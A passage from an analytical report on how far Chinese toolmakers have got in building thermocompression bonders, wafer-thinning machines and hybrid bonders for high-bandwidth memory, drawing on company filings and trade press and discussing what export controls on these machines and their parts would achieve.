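The gap in orders is large. Micron reportedly ordered around 50 bonders from Hanmi in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025). Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) reports that in late July 2026 ASMPT announced orders for more than 50 thermocompression machines. These machines were for attaching AI chips to substrates, so they are closer to what PrecisioNext has been sampling than to HBM bonders.

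China's largest toolmakers seem to be concentrating on packaging machines other than thermocompression bonders. In October 2026 Naura announced that it would buy a Beijing maker of hybrid bonders, according to Securities Daily's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026). If the government urgently wanted thermocompression bonders, it could direct one of these much larger companies to help.

The public record could also be incomplete. It is unclear, for example, whose bonders stacked the HBM that Huawei is shipping. They may well be imported, but a Chinese company supplying Huawei would have good reason to keep quiet, and outside observers would then underestimate China's progress.

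### What China can still buy from abroad

Chinese bonder makers have had to compete in their home market with Hanmi, the South Korean market leader. Hanmi supplied thermocompression bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025), but the number is unclear. South Korea's exports of chip equipment to China rose 42.4% that year, to $1.4 billion, but this figure covers every kind of machine, and about half of the exports went to the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK hynix.

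In May 2025 EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping bonders to them. TrendForce repeated this as a rumour, amid speculation that Washington was about to tighten its controls on Chinese HBM. Chinese orders had reportedly been rising only three weeks earlier. EE Times China expected a halt to slow China's expansion sharply and to raise memory makers' costs per wafer by nearly 30%, partly through lower yields. That increase would hurt a commercial firm badly, but a state that wanted the memory for strategic reasons would probably pay it.

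ASMPT may also have stopped shipping thermocompression bonders to some Chinese customers. PrecisioNext claimed this in August 2025, but it competes with ASMPT and used the claim to argue that China needed a domestic supplier, so the claim is weak evidence on its own.

If Hanmi did stop, it was interested in China again by March 2026, when it officially sponsored the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai and unveiled three new machines there, according to The Asia Business Daily. Two place chips side by side on an interposer. The third, the Wide TC Bonder, is for future HBM with larger dies. Hanmi planned to launch it in the second half of 2026, but by October had postponed the launch to 2027, according to *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch, expands 2.5D AI chip packaging* (Chiang, 2026).

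A stand at a trade fair suggests that a company wants to sell, but it doesn't prove that the company is delivering machines. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Hanmi is shipping HBM bonders to Chinese customers, or whether it would need a licence to do so. It seems fairly safe to say that some Chinese factories have Hanmi bonders from 2024, and that these would keep working for some time after a ban.

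### Why production orders are missing

Imports may have kept Chinese bonders out of factories. A memory maker that can buy from Hanmi has little reason to risk its stacks on an unproven machine, and without production use the Chinese machines stay unproven. If so, a cutoff would speed up domestic bonder makers. Alternatively, customers may have found the Chinese machines too slow or unreliable, in which case a cutoff would mainly force those customers to use worse equipment.

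Sales of ordinary die bonders fit the first explanation. In 2021 Chinese makers had only 3% of the mainland market for die bonders of all kinds, according to *精密焊接装联设备领军企业，多措并举切入半导体封装领域* (2024), a broker's report that forecast a share of about 12% by 2025. Many of these machines are much easier to build than an HBM bonder, yet Chinese buyers evidently preferred foreign suppliers. It is unclear from these figures whether they did so out of habit or because the foreign machines were better.

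On the other hand, both PrecisioNext and Quick sell other die bonders in quantity. Chinese customers will buy from them when a machine is good enough, so the availability of imports cannot be the only explanation. Loong's slow heating also suggests a technical gap. Still, customers could reasonably trust a company's die bonders for optical modules but not for HBM, because a bad optical-module bonder spoils one cheap part at a time, while a bad HBM bonder can ruin a stack of a dozen expensive dies.

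There may also have been few orders to win, so a Chinese bonder could be adequate and still have no customer. A bonder that places 500 dies an hour, for 20 hours a day and 300 days a year, handles 3 million dies a year, enough for 250,000 twelve-layer stacks before losses. Forty such bonders could produce 10 million stacks a year. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM, so a few dozen bonders would probably cover their needs for now, and they may have already bought those from Hanmi.

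The missing orders are more worrying for PrecisioNext than for Quick. PrecisioNext had made samples for more than ten customers by October 2025, several months after the rumour about Hanmi gave those customers a good reason to want a second supplier. Quick's prototype was new in 2025 or early 2026, and a memory maker is unlikely to have qualified it within a few months.

A cutoff would probably make little difference to how soon China has a prototype, because it already has at least two. Quick saw a market without a ban, and began developing its bonder at about the time that Hanmi was selling to Chinese customers. A cutoff would matter more after the prototype stage, because memory makers would have to give domestic machines time on their production lines, real dies, and engineers to find out why stacks were failing. Quick and PrecisioNext cannot easily get this help while their customers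 have a better option. It could shorten qualification considerably, though a heater that is too slow or drifts too much would still need redesigning. A ban that also covered components might slow the Chinese makers down, depending on how many of their parts come from abroad.

Imports have helped domestic makers in one respect, by showing engineers where their own designs fall short. A factory that owns a Hanmi bonder can run the same dies through it and a Chinese machine, then compare the results. China would therefore be better placed under a ban than a state that had never been able to buy foreign bonders.

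Even without a ban, a shortage of bonders may provide a milder test of the two explanations. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi is expanding its output but has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027. If Hanmi serves its Korean, American and Taiwanese customers first, Chinese memory makers may have to choose between a long wait and a domestic machine. A repeat order from the same factory would be much better evidence that the domestic machine worked than a first order, which would mainly show that the factory was short of bonders.

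## Wafer-thinning machines and how far China can already make them

China is further along with thinning machines than with thermocompression bonders. Hwatsing, a Tianjin company that built its business on polishing machines, had shipped more than 20 thinning machines by June 2026 and had orders for another 39, according to its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about a planned share sale. Its customers include leading Chinese memory makers, though it is unclear whether they use the machines for HBM.

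### From 775 micrometres to 40

To thin a wafer, the manufacturer first glues it face down to a rigid carrier, a disc of glass or silicon. The adhesive has to cover the bumps and be uniformly thick, because a grinder cuts parallel to the surface the carrier rests on. Wherever the adhesive is 2 micrometres too thick, even a perfect grinder will leave the silicon 2 micrometres too thin.

Wafers have rounded edges, so grinding away most of the back would leave a thin, sharp rim that chips. Manufacturers often trim the edge first, and Hwatsing sells a separate machine for this.

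Thinning a wafer to 40 micrometres means removing 735 micrometres, or 95% of the silicon. Coarse grinding takes off most of this within minutes, and fine grinding and polishing then remove the damaged layer beneath. Any cracks left in the back of a die could make it break when the bonder peels it off its tape or presses on it.

For HBM, the grinder also has to stop at the right depth. Grinding into the copper vias would smear copper across the silicon, which can ruin the circuits. Manufacturers therefore usually stop a few micrometres short, then expose the tips of the vias by etching and polishing.

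The wafer then needs thorough cleaning. A 10-micrometre speck of dust could keep two dies from joining, because the gap between dies in Samsung's 12-layer stack is only 7 micrometres. Finally, the manufacturer fixes the wafer to sticky tape on a frame and releases the carrier, for example by shining a laser through the glass to break down the adhesive, which leaves only the tape supporting the wafer.

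### Why a micrometre matters more on a thin wafer

Engineers judge a thinned wafer partly by its total thickness variation (TTV). Hwatsing's share prospectus (华海清科, 2026) defines this as the difference between a wafer's greatest and smallest thickness. A TTV of 2 micrometres is about 0.3% of the thickness of a 775-micrometre wafer, but 5% for a 40-micrometre wafer and nearly 7% for a 30-micrometre one.

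A die's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness. A die 41 micrometres thick is about 16% stiffer than one 39 micrometres thick, so the two may warp differently.

Uneven silicon also makes it harder to expose the vias. Suppose the manufacturer aims to leave 2 micrometres of silicon over them, but with a TTV of 2 micrometres the layer ranges from 1 to 3. Etching away 3 micrometres uncovers the last of the vias, but by then the first ones stick out by 2 micrometres. The manufacturer has to level them before it can make good connections on that side.

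Much of the variation causes little trouble in bonding, as long as the thickness changes gradually. If the thickness of a 300-millimetre wafer changes evenly by 2 micrometres from one side to the other, it changes by less than 0.1 micrometres across a die 10 millimetres wide. The bonder can also adjust to a die that is too thick all over, because it detects contact before it presses hard. Local unevenness is worse, because a change of 1 micrometre across a single die would use up half of the 2 micrometres of tilt that Kulicke & Soffa allowed in its slides.

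Small differences can also add up over a stack. Twelve dies from the thickest part of the wafer would make a stack 24 micrometres taller than twelve from the thinnest part, a difference of more than half a die's thickness. If the manufacturer picked dies at random, most of the differences would cancel out, and nearly all stacks would be within about 6 micrometres of the average height. A TTV of 1 or 2 micrometres is therefore a nuisance but probably manageable for HBM with solder bumps, while hybrid bonding tolerates much less unevenness.

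### What the Japanese makers are good at

DISCO's main rival in thinning machines is Tokyo Seimitsu, also of Japan. DISCO started in 1937 as a maker of grinding wheels and later moved into machines. It still makes both, which is probably a large part of its advantage.

A grinding wheel is made of diamond grit held in a softer binder. As the grit gets blunt, the binder should wear away just fast enough to expose fresh grit. Blunt diamonds rub against the silicon and damage it if the binder is too hard, and a binder that is too soft makes the wheel wear down quickly, so the thickness is harder to control. The right balance depends on how fast the wheel spins, how quickly the machine lowers it, how stiff the machine is and how the coolant flows. A company that makes both wheels and machines can adjust either to suit the other, and it can learn from the worn wheels of thousands of machines. Tokyo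 Seimitsu also makes precision measuring instruments, which is useful experience for building a machine that must measure and correct its own errors.

Some of the Japanese lead may be due to habit, since a chipmaker that has spent months tuning a process on a DISCO machine has little reason to repeat the work on another company's machine.

Hwatsing was still designing its own wheels and spindles in June 2026, so it presumably buys them. It is also catching up with some of DISCO's methods, such as TAIKO, in which the grinder thins only the middle of the wafer and leaves a thick ring around the edge to keep it stiff. Hwatsing had built a first prototype for this kind of thinning and was testing it.

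### Hwatsing's progress since 2023

Customers began approving Hwatsing's thinning machines in 2023 and started placing batch orders about two years later, in 2025. The company must also have spent time developing the machines before the first approvals. The table shows the revenue that Hwatsing reported to the exchange, in millions of renminbi.

| Period | Thinning, edge-trimming and related machines | Polishing machines |
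|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 2,278 |
| 2024 | 31 | 2,957 |
| 2025 | 121 | 3,791 |
| January to March 2026 | 92 | 981 |

The revenue is better evidence than the shipments, because a toolmaker can ship a machine for a trial and get it back. Hwatsing links its revenue growth to customers formally accepting the machines, so at least some of the 20 or so must have passed their tests.

Hwatsing describes itself as third in the Chinese market, behind DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu, but it is a distant third. It estimates that China spent about RMB 3 billion on thinning machines in 2025. Even if all of its RMB 121 million had come from thinning machines, its share would have been about 4%. The gap may be closing, as its orders for thinning and related machines stood at RMB 603 million at the end of May 2026.

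The company's technical claims are more impressive. In its prospectus, Hwatsing says its machines can thin stacked wafers to less than 5 micrometres, with a total thickness variation of 0.2 micrometres at best, and that they beat foreign competitors on both measures. In its reply to the exchange later that month, it repeated the 0.2 figure but left out "at best". A manufacturer would care more about the typical result, and about whether the machine could still achieve it after several thousand wafers. The figures may also come from wafers bonded permanently to one another, with no layer of temporary adhesive to make the grinding uneven.

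Hwatsing also had a reason to present its machines favourably, because it was trying to raise up to RMB 3.8 billion from investors. But in the risk section of the same prospectus, the company concedes that it has had too few chances to test its machines on the most advanced production lines, and that it trails leaders such as Applied Materials.

### Are the machines thinning HBM?

Hwatsing's polishers are fairly clearly in use for HBM. The company told the exchange that they are baseline machines on some Chinese lines for HBM and other advanced packaging, which normally means a factory has built its process around them and judges other machines against their results. A newer polisher was still in trials on a leading memory maker's HBM line in November 2026, according to 中财网's *华海清科平台化突破 HBM与先进封装驱动增长* (2026).

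The evidence for the thinning machines is weaker. In the prospectus, Hwatsing says some leading Chinese memory makers use its thinning, trimming and polishing machines together on a large scale. But memory makers thin wafers for flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives, as well as for HBM, and Hwatsing sells its machines for both. It names no customer that uses them to thin HBM wafers in volume.

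Hwatsing first shipped a new 12-inch thinning machine for advanced memory in the first half of 2026, 박 reported in September. A first shipment usually marks the start of a customer's trials. The machine may be the Versatile-GH300, which Hwatsing markets for advanced memory and which was shipping in batches by November, according to 中财网. But Hwatsing told the exchange in June that customers had already finished testing the GH300 on their production lines, so either those tests took only a few months or the new machine is a different model.

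Another of its machines, which thins wafers and mounts them on tape, was already shipping in volume by April, according to TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026). TrendForce relied on a report in EE Times China. It is unclear how many of these machines went to HBM lines.

A state would not need many thinning machines to make HBM. In the previous section's example, forty bonders make 10 million twelve-layer stacks a year. That would take 120 million dies, or 240,000 wafers if each wafer provided 500 good dies. A machine that thinned only 10 wafers an hour, for 20 hours a day and 300 days a year, would thin 60,000 wafers a year, so four machines would be enough, ignoring losses and breakdowns. Hwatsing's Beijing factory can build up to six machines a month. If they are good enough for HBM, China could probably replace imported grinders on its HBM lines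 within a year, as long as Hwatsing could still get the parts.

### Other Chinese makers

Hwatsing's prospectus lists no Chinese competitor in thinning, but TrendForce also names JSG as a maker of thinning tools. In August 2025 Hwatsing invested in Bohongyuan, a Suzhou company that makes grinding, polishing and thinning machines. There is little public evidence that either company supplies HBM lines.

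AMEC, China's leading maker of etching machines, is developing a plasma dicing machine for the next step, cutting the thinned wafer into dies. A saw can chip the edges of thin dies and start cracks. The plasma machine instead uses a reactive gas to etch narrow trenches between the dies. 박 reports that it reached trials with major Chinese customers in 2026. AMEC already sells machines that etch the holes for vias, so it has long experience of cutting deep, narrow gaps in silicon. The company aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, partly by buying other companies.

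### Did experience with polishing help?

Hwatsing's skill in polishing probably saved it time in developing a thinning machine, because thinning includes polishing. Its Versatile-GP300 grinds, polishes and cleans wafers in a single machine. According to the company's prospectus, the machine measures a wafer's thickness before polishing, then presses harder on some zones than on others to even it out. It keeps measuring as it polishes and adjusts the pressure to bring the total thickness variation (TTV) within a set limit. Hwatsing's ordinary polishers also vary the pressure by zone, so its engineers did not have to invent the method.

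The polisher can correct some of the grinder's errors, so a newcomer could get a good final result with a grinder slightly less accurate than DISCO's. But polishing is slow and removes only a thin layer, so it cannot fix a badly ground wafer.

Polishing experience helps less with the grinding itself, because a polisher presses a soft pad against the wafer, while a grinder drives a hard wheel into it and has to stay rigid to within a fraction of a micrometre. Hwatsing's unfinished work on wheels and spindles is consistent with this.

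The polishing business also gave Hwatsing customers. It had shipped more than 1,000 polishers by April 2026, and it wins more than 90% of polisher orders at some leading Chinese chipmakers. Its engineers already work at customers' sites, so a factory could try a Hwatsing grinder without taking on an unfamiliar supplier.

Hwatsing's sales of ion implanters suggest that these relationships may have mattered as much as the technical overlap. Implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, which has little to do with polishing. Hwatsing acquired the business by buying another company in December 2024. Customers were testing the implanters in 2024 and placed batch orders from 2025, and shipments had passed 20 by June 2026. The thinning machines have much the same record. The comparison is rough, because the acquired company had already developed the implanters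 and found their first customers. Still, Chinese chipmakers were evidently willing to try domestic machines of both kinds. A state whose factories had no established local toolmaker would probably need longer, even if its engineers could build a good grinder.

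## Whether hybrid bonders are harder to copy

Chinese toolmakers seem to have got further with hybrid bonders than with thermocompression bonders, although hybrid bonders ought to be harder to copy because they place chips several times more precisely and need much cleaner surfaces. Naura, China's largest chip-equipment maker, has reported batch orders for a hybrid bonder. Piotech, a Shenyang company that mainly makes machines for depositing thin films, says its hybrid bonding equipment is in large-scale production. There is no public sign of a production order for any Chinese thermocompression bonder.

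### How hybrid bonding works

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads and the insulator around them, usually silicon oxide, without solder to even out differences in height, so the surfaces have to fit together almost perfectly. Manufacturers generally use it when the connections are 10 micrometres apart or less, according to 东兴证券 (2026), a Chinese stockbroker.

The manufacturer first polishes the surface until it is nearly flat at the scale of atoms. Copper usually wears away a little faster than oxide, so the copper pads end up slightly recessed. Engineers want a recess of only a few nanometres, because a pad that sticks up keeps the oxide around it from touching the other surface, and a pad that is too deep doesn't reach the one opposite.

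The maximum recess allowed above each copper pad depends on how much the copper expands in the final bake. Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, so a pad 1 micrometre thick grows about 4 nanometres taller when heated by 250°C. The surrounding oxide hardly expands and stops the pad from growing sideways, which can roughly double the upward growth. Two facing pads can therefore close a gap of about 8 to 17 nanometres. The polisher has to keep every pad on a 300-millimetre wafer within that limit.

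Next, a plasma (a gas of charged particles) makes the oxide reactive. A rinse in pure water leaves the surface covered in pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms, which attract those on the other surface. The bonder lines up the two pieces and brings them together at room temperature, and the oxide sticks within seconds. Finally, an oven bakes many bonded wafers at once, which makes the oxide bond permanent and causes the copper pads to expand, touch and fuse.

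The bonder itself doesn't have to heat anything, so its makers avoid what is probably the hardest part of building a thermocompression bonder.

### What one speck of dust does

In Samsung's 12-layer stack, a speck of dust 1 micrometre across would usually do no harm, because the dies are 7 micrometres apart and filling material surrounds the speck. Hybrid bonding leaves no gap between the dies, so the same speck holds their surfaces apart. Because silicon is stiff, they stay apart for some distance around the speck.

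The size of the resulting void depends on how strongly the silicon resists bending and how strongly the surfaces attract each other. For a thin die on a thick wafer, the standard theory of bending plates gives a radius of roughly

R = (2Et³h² / 3W)^¼

Here E is the stiffness of silicon (about 170 gigapascals), t is the die's thickness, h is the height of the speck, and W is the energy needed to pull apart a square metre of bonded surface, perhaps 0.2 joules before baking. For a 1-micrometre speck under a die 40 micrometres thick, R is about 0.44 millimetres. The void is nearly a millimetre across and, with pads 10 micrometres apart, covers the area of about 6,000 connections. Between two wafers of full thickness, the same speck leaves a void about 7 millimetres across.

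Stronger attraction helps surprisingly little. Because of the fourth root, making W five times larger shrinks the void by only a third.

A twelve-layer stack of dies 10 millimetres square has about 12 square centimetres of bonded surface. If specks land at random, 90% of stacks will be free of them only if there are no more than about six per wafer. The real requirement may be a bit looser, because some specks would land where there are no connections. But it applies to the wafer after every step, including cutting and handling.

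Chinese manufacturers seem to be running into this problem. *拓荆科技上半年归母净利增长13倍* (郭, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Piotech added a machine that repairs voids between bonded surfaces. The company would have little reason to develop one unless its customers had voids to repair.

### Bonding whole wafers

A wafer-to-wafer bonder has an easier task. It aligns each pair of wafers once and joins hundreds of dies at a time, so it can work slowly. The wafers also stay whole from polishing through cleaning to bonding.

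Hybrid bonding lets manufacturers pack the connections closely. In *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (2025), Vardaman, the president of the research firm TechSearch International, reproduces a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec. It shows the spacing between wafer-to-wafer connections shrinking from 2 micrometres to 0.4, and between die-to-wafer connections from about 10 micrometres to 2. I-Connect007 reports that in May 2026 imec and EV Group, an Austrian maker of wafer bonders, presented wafer-to-wafer connections 0.2 micrometres apart.

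YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, builds the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* reports that YMTC has mass-produced flash with this process, Xtacking, for years, and that TechInsights considers it a leading example of hybrid bonding. YMTC's engineers must therefore know how to polish, clean and bond wafers in volume.

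That isn't the same as knowing how to build the bonder. Piotech acknowledges in its annual report for 2025 that EV Group and Tokyo Electron, of Japan, hold most of the world market for wafer-bonding machines, so YMTC probably learned to bond wafers on their machines. Still, YMTC's factory would be an excellent place for a domestic toolmaker to test a machine, because the staff can already recognize a good bond.

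HBM also suits wafer-to-wafer bonding much less well than YMTC's flash does. A flash chip needs one bond between two wafers, while a twelve-layer stack needs twelve working DRAM dies, and the manufacturer cannot leave out bad dies when bonding whole wafers. Assuming perfect bonding and no repair of faulty dies, if 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 81% of two-layer chips will have two good dies, but only 28% of twelve-layer stacks will have twelve. If 80% work, only 7% of twelve-layer stacks will. A state might accept losing most of its stacks for a while, but it would lose most of its DRAM with them.

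XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that YMTC controls, is trying to use hybrid bonding for HBM. It started the project around 2024 using YMTC's technology and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. That would be enough for 125,000 twelve-layer stacks a month before bonding losses, if the figure counts incoming DRAM wafers and each has 500 good dies. But in early 2026 XMC was still developing the vertical wiring that runs through the chips. It also has to get DRAM dies from another company, most likely CXMT, with which YMTC was reportedly exploring a partnership.

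### Placing one die at a time

Piotech's (拓荆科技) *2026年半年度报告* (2026) lists HBM as a main use of die-to-wafer bonding, and 3D memory and image sensors as main uses of wafer-to-wafer bonding. This is probably because die-to-wafer bonding lets the manufacturer leave out bad dies.

Bonding is difficult because the manufacturer has to cut the wafer into dies after polishing it. Cutting makes dust, and the dies then sit on sticky tape that can leave residue. They need cleaning and plasma treatment again, and after that nothing can touch the side to be bonded. Piotech uses one machine to clean and activate the wafer and the cut dies, and another to pick up the dies and place them.

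The second machine has to be fast as well as clean. *NHanced Leads the Industry in Hybrid Bonding Production* (2025), from the American packaging company NHanced Semiconductors, reports that a Besi machine bought for the company's factory aligns dies to 200 nanometres and handles up to 2,000 an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. These figures come from a press release and are presumably best-case. Quick movements shake the machine, and moving parts shed particles over an open wafer.

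The machine also has to stay at a very steady temperature, even though it doesn't heat the dies. Warming a 100-millimetre steel part by a tenth of a degree would use up more than half of the 200 nanometres.

Waiting is another problem, because activated surfaces gradually become less reactive and collect dust. Placing 500 dies at 2,000 an hour takes 15 minutes per layer, and longer if the machine stops. Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes a single system designed to limit these waits, track each die and keep everything clean.

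A newcomer could relax the accuracy requirement somewhat by using larger pads. If pads 5 micrometres wide are 10 micrometres apart, a die that lands 0.5 micrometres off in one direction still has 90% of each pad's width in contact. With pads 0.5 micrometres wide, the same error would leave no copper overlapping. A state making HBM could therefore start with widely spaced pads and a bonder less accurate than Besi's. Larger pads wouldn't relax the cleanliness requirement in this way, because a void a millimetre wide ruins connections of any practical size.

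| | Thermocompression bonder | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it joins at a time | One die | One die | Two whole wafers |
| Temperature while joining | Up to about 280°C | Room temperature | Room temperature |
| Placement accuracy | 1.5 to 2 micrometres (Hanmi) | 0.2 micrometres (Besi, according to NHanced) | Fine enough for pads 2 micrometres apart or less |
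| Speed | Typically 500 to 1,000 dies an hour | Up to 2,000 dies an hour | Hundreds of dies per bond |
| Void from a 1-micrometre speck | Usually none | About 1 millimetre | About 7 millimetres |
| Leading foreign makers | Hanmi | Besi | EV Group, Tokyo Electron |
| Furthest Chinese progress | Customer samples | Batch orders (Naura) | Large-scale production (Piotech, probably) |

Hybrid bonding is also more expensive. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026), SK hynix ordered a production system in March 2026 for about 20 billion won ($15 million), nearly seven times the price of one of Hanmi's HBM bonders. But the system combines a Besi bonder with polishing and plasma machines from Applied Materials, so the bonder alone must cost much less.

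### How far the Chinese makers have got

Naura launched its die-to-wafer bonder, the Qomola HPD30, in March 2026. Naura was among the first Chinese companies to complete tests of such a process at a customer's site, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). In its report for the first half of 2026, Naura listed two hybrid bonders, one of each type. 박 describes the die-to-wafer machine as having reached customer adoption, while Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* cites the half-year report as evidence that the machine has passed customer verification and won mass orders.

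That puts Naura's bonder past qualification, a stage that neither PrecisioNext nor Quick has publicly reached with a thermocompression bonder. It is unclear how many machines customers have ordered or what they will use them for. Yicai's examples, 3D integration on wafers and combining different kinds of chips, could mean bonding a single layer. Stacking twelve layers leaves much less room for error, because one bad bond can ruin the whole stack.

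Naura doesn't seem to think its own bonder is enough. In October 2026 it agreed to pay RMB 405 million ($60.5 million) for Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing maker of hybrid bonders. Naura said the startup had received repeat orders but that its main products were still in development and validation. Nuohe Jianwei has little revenue and lost RMB 29.9 million in 2025, so Naura may mainly want its engineers and designs. The price is only about four times what SK hynix paid for one production system, so a large toolmaker can enter this business cheaply.

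Piotech has been selling bonders for longer. In its 2024 annual report, it described its wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder and its machine for cleaning and activating dies as in industrial use, but did not say this of its die-to-wafer bonder. The Chinese stockbroker Longone (2026) puts Piotech's 2024 sales of bonders and related equipment at RMB 96 million, up about 49% on the year before. That was 2% of the company's revenue, and less than SK hynix paid for its one system. Longone also reports repeat orders for bonding and surface-preparation machines.

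The company now also sells machines that measure how accurately and how strongly wafers have bonded. Its new products in the first half of 2026 included a die-to-wafer fusion bonder, which joins surfaces without making electrical connections.

In September 2026 Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, said hybrid bonding was already in large-scale production and that some of the company's other bonding machines were still in customer trials, according to 财联社's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产* (2026). He apparently didn't distinguish between the two types of hybrid bonder. Given the company's earlier reports, he most likely meant the wafer-to-wafer machine, so his statement doesn't show that Piotech's die-to-wafer machine is ready for HBM.

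Lü also said that the RMB 4.6 billion Piotech had raised from investors in 2026 would go mainly towards a centre for 3D-integration equipment. But in June, *半导体设备巨头拓荆科技完成46亿元定增* (朱, 2026) found no mention of hybrid bonders in the company's plans for the money. Those plans set aside RMB 3.5 billion for a factory and a research centre, both focused on thin-film deposition, and the rest for working capital. Piotech may have changed its priorities, or its chairman may have emphasised what investors most wanted to hear.

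Much less is public about the other two makers. Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for stacking DRAM, but Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready the machine was for mass production. U-Precision offers equipment for HBM packaging, though it is unclear what the equipment does or whether any HBM maker has bought it. For now, neither company's equipment is much evidence of Chinese capability.

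### Harder to use than to build

Unlike the makers of thermocompression bonders, Naura and Piotech have the advantage of size and experience with related machines. Hybrid bonding depends heavily on preparing surfaces, which is routine for companies that equip the front end of a chip factory. Piotech makes machines that deposit the oxide films, Naura makes cleaning equipment, and Hwatsing makes polishers. Chinese materials suppliers are catching up too. SEMI's notes from a 2026 conference describe China as a significant source of wet chemicals, gases and deposition materials.

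They also have customers with a strong reason to buy. US export controls limit China's ability to shrink transistors, so stacking chips is one of its few remaining ways to catch up, analysts told Hsiao (2026) in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*. Huawei has built a strategy around stacking. Its plan, as 朱 describes it, splits a processor's logic between two layers of silicon and joins them with connections 1.5 micrometres apart, aligned to within 0.5 micrometres. The state also has a direct interest, since the national chip fund is Piotech's largest shareholder.

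The foreign leaders have had less time to get ahead, at least in die-to-wafer bonding. In December 2025, NHanced described its Besi machine as the first of its kind in the world to enter production. In September 2025, EV Group launched what it called the first dedicated machine for measuring the alignment of every die on a wafer, according to I-Connect007. TrendForce describes even the bonders from SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, as less mature. A Chinese maker entering now might be a few years behind the leader, whereas Hanmi's thermocompression bonders have already been used in HBM factories for years.

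Hybrid bonders are harder to copy in one way, because the market is young and there are few machines to learn from. Yicai reports that the research firm Yole expects the market to grow by over 21% a year to $397 million in 2030, which implies sales of only about $150 million in 2025. With a market that small, few engineers have run die-to-wafer machines in production, and there are few worn-out parts to examine.

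A state would also have to make several machines work together. A poor thermocompression bond may come from the bonder, but a void in a hybrid bond could come from the polisher, the saw, the cleaning bath, the plasma chamber, the bonder or the air in the room. China has companies that make nearly all of these machines, but it would still need to find out which one was causing the voids. Applied Materials and Besi have an advantage here because they sell a complete system.

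SK hynix's experience suggests how much work remains after a bonder functions. In April 2026, Kim Jong-hoon, one of its technical leaders, announced that the company had validated its 12-layer hybrid-bonded stack. He gave no yield figures, but said the company was much better prepared than two years earlier. So one of the world's best HBM makers, able to buy from any supplier, spent at least two years on this and still didn't have a yield it was happy with. It also planned to test a hybrid bonder from Hanwha Semitech, and by July was evaluating one on a production line, according to a photo caption in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026).

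Wafer-to-wafer bonders are therefore probably no longer a serious obstacle for China, although it is unclear how Piotech's machines compare with EV Group's. Die-to-wafer bonders are harder to judge. Naura's orders are good evidence that a Chinese company can build a usable one, but HBM requires the machine to make a dozen clean bonds in a row. The obstacle to that seems to be mostly the surrounding process, so a state with a perfect copy of Besi's bonder would still have most of the work left to do.

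Hanmi's sales in China may have held back orders for domestic thermocompression bonders, and Naura has far more money and engineers than PrecisioNext or Quick. The order books therefore don't prove that thermocompression bonders are harder to build. If Beijing gave them the same attention as hybrid bonders, the gap might close quickly.

### Whether HBM needs hybrid bonding

Current HBM does not need hybrid bonding, because JEDEC relaxed the height limit for stacks. A 16-layer stack contains 17 chips, including the base chip. If they were all equally thick and filled the whole height, each layer would have about 42 micrometres under the old 720-micrometre limit and 46 under the new 775-micrometre one. Bumps and filling might take up 10 micrometres of that, leaving 32 or 36 for the silicon. The extra few micrometres make a die about a third stiffer, and so easier to handle. With 20 layers,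 though, even the new limit would leave only 27 micrometres for the silicon, which is thinner than the dies in today's stacks. Hybrid bonding would free the 10 micrometres taken up by bumps and filling, leaving room for thicker dies.

TrendForce reported in April 2026 that the industry expected hybrid bonding to arrive gradually with 16-layer HBM4, starting in late 2026 or 2027. Semiconductor Engineering's forecast of mass adoption with HBM5 looks more likely, since SK hynix says its existing method can already fit 16 layers within the height limit. The company plans to keep improving that method because hybrid bonding is still too expensive. Chip Scale Review (2026) forecasts that bumps and hybrid bonding will both be used, in different products.

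A state cut off from foreign suppliers could therefore make HBM4 without hybrid bonders, and would probably find that easier. But if China's factories cannot get enough thermocompression bonders, they could try to stack memory with the hybrid bonders that Naura and Piotech already sell, and accept low yields while they learn. XMC's project is a step toward this. Inspectors who counted only thermocompression bonders could miss memory made this way.

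## The precision parts inside the machines

Even if China can build its own bonders and grinders, other countries could try to deny it the parts for them. This would probably work less well than denying whole machines. Most of the parts are ordinary industrial goods with many suppliers, and Chinese companies already make some version of nearly all of them. The best candidates for a second chokepoint are the fast heaters in thermocompression bonders and the diamond wheels in grinders, but denying either would more likely slow China down than stop it.

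### What Chinese toolmakers buy

Toolmakers buy much of what goes into their machines. 快克智能 (Quick Intelligent) reports that materials made up 81% of the cost of the die-bonding machines it sold in 2025, or about RMB 237,000 ($33,000) per machine. For its soldering equipment, the figure was 68%. Materials include frames and sheet metal as well as precision parts. Most of these machines were also much simpler than an HBM bonder.

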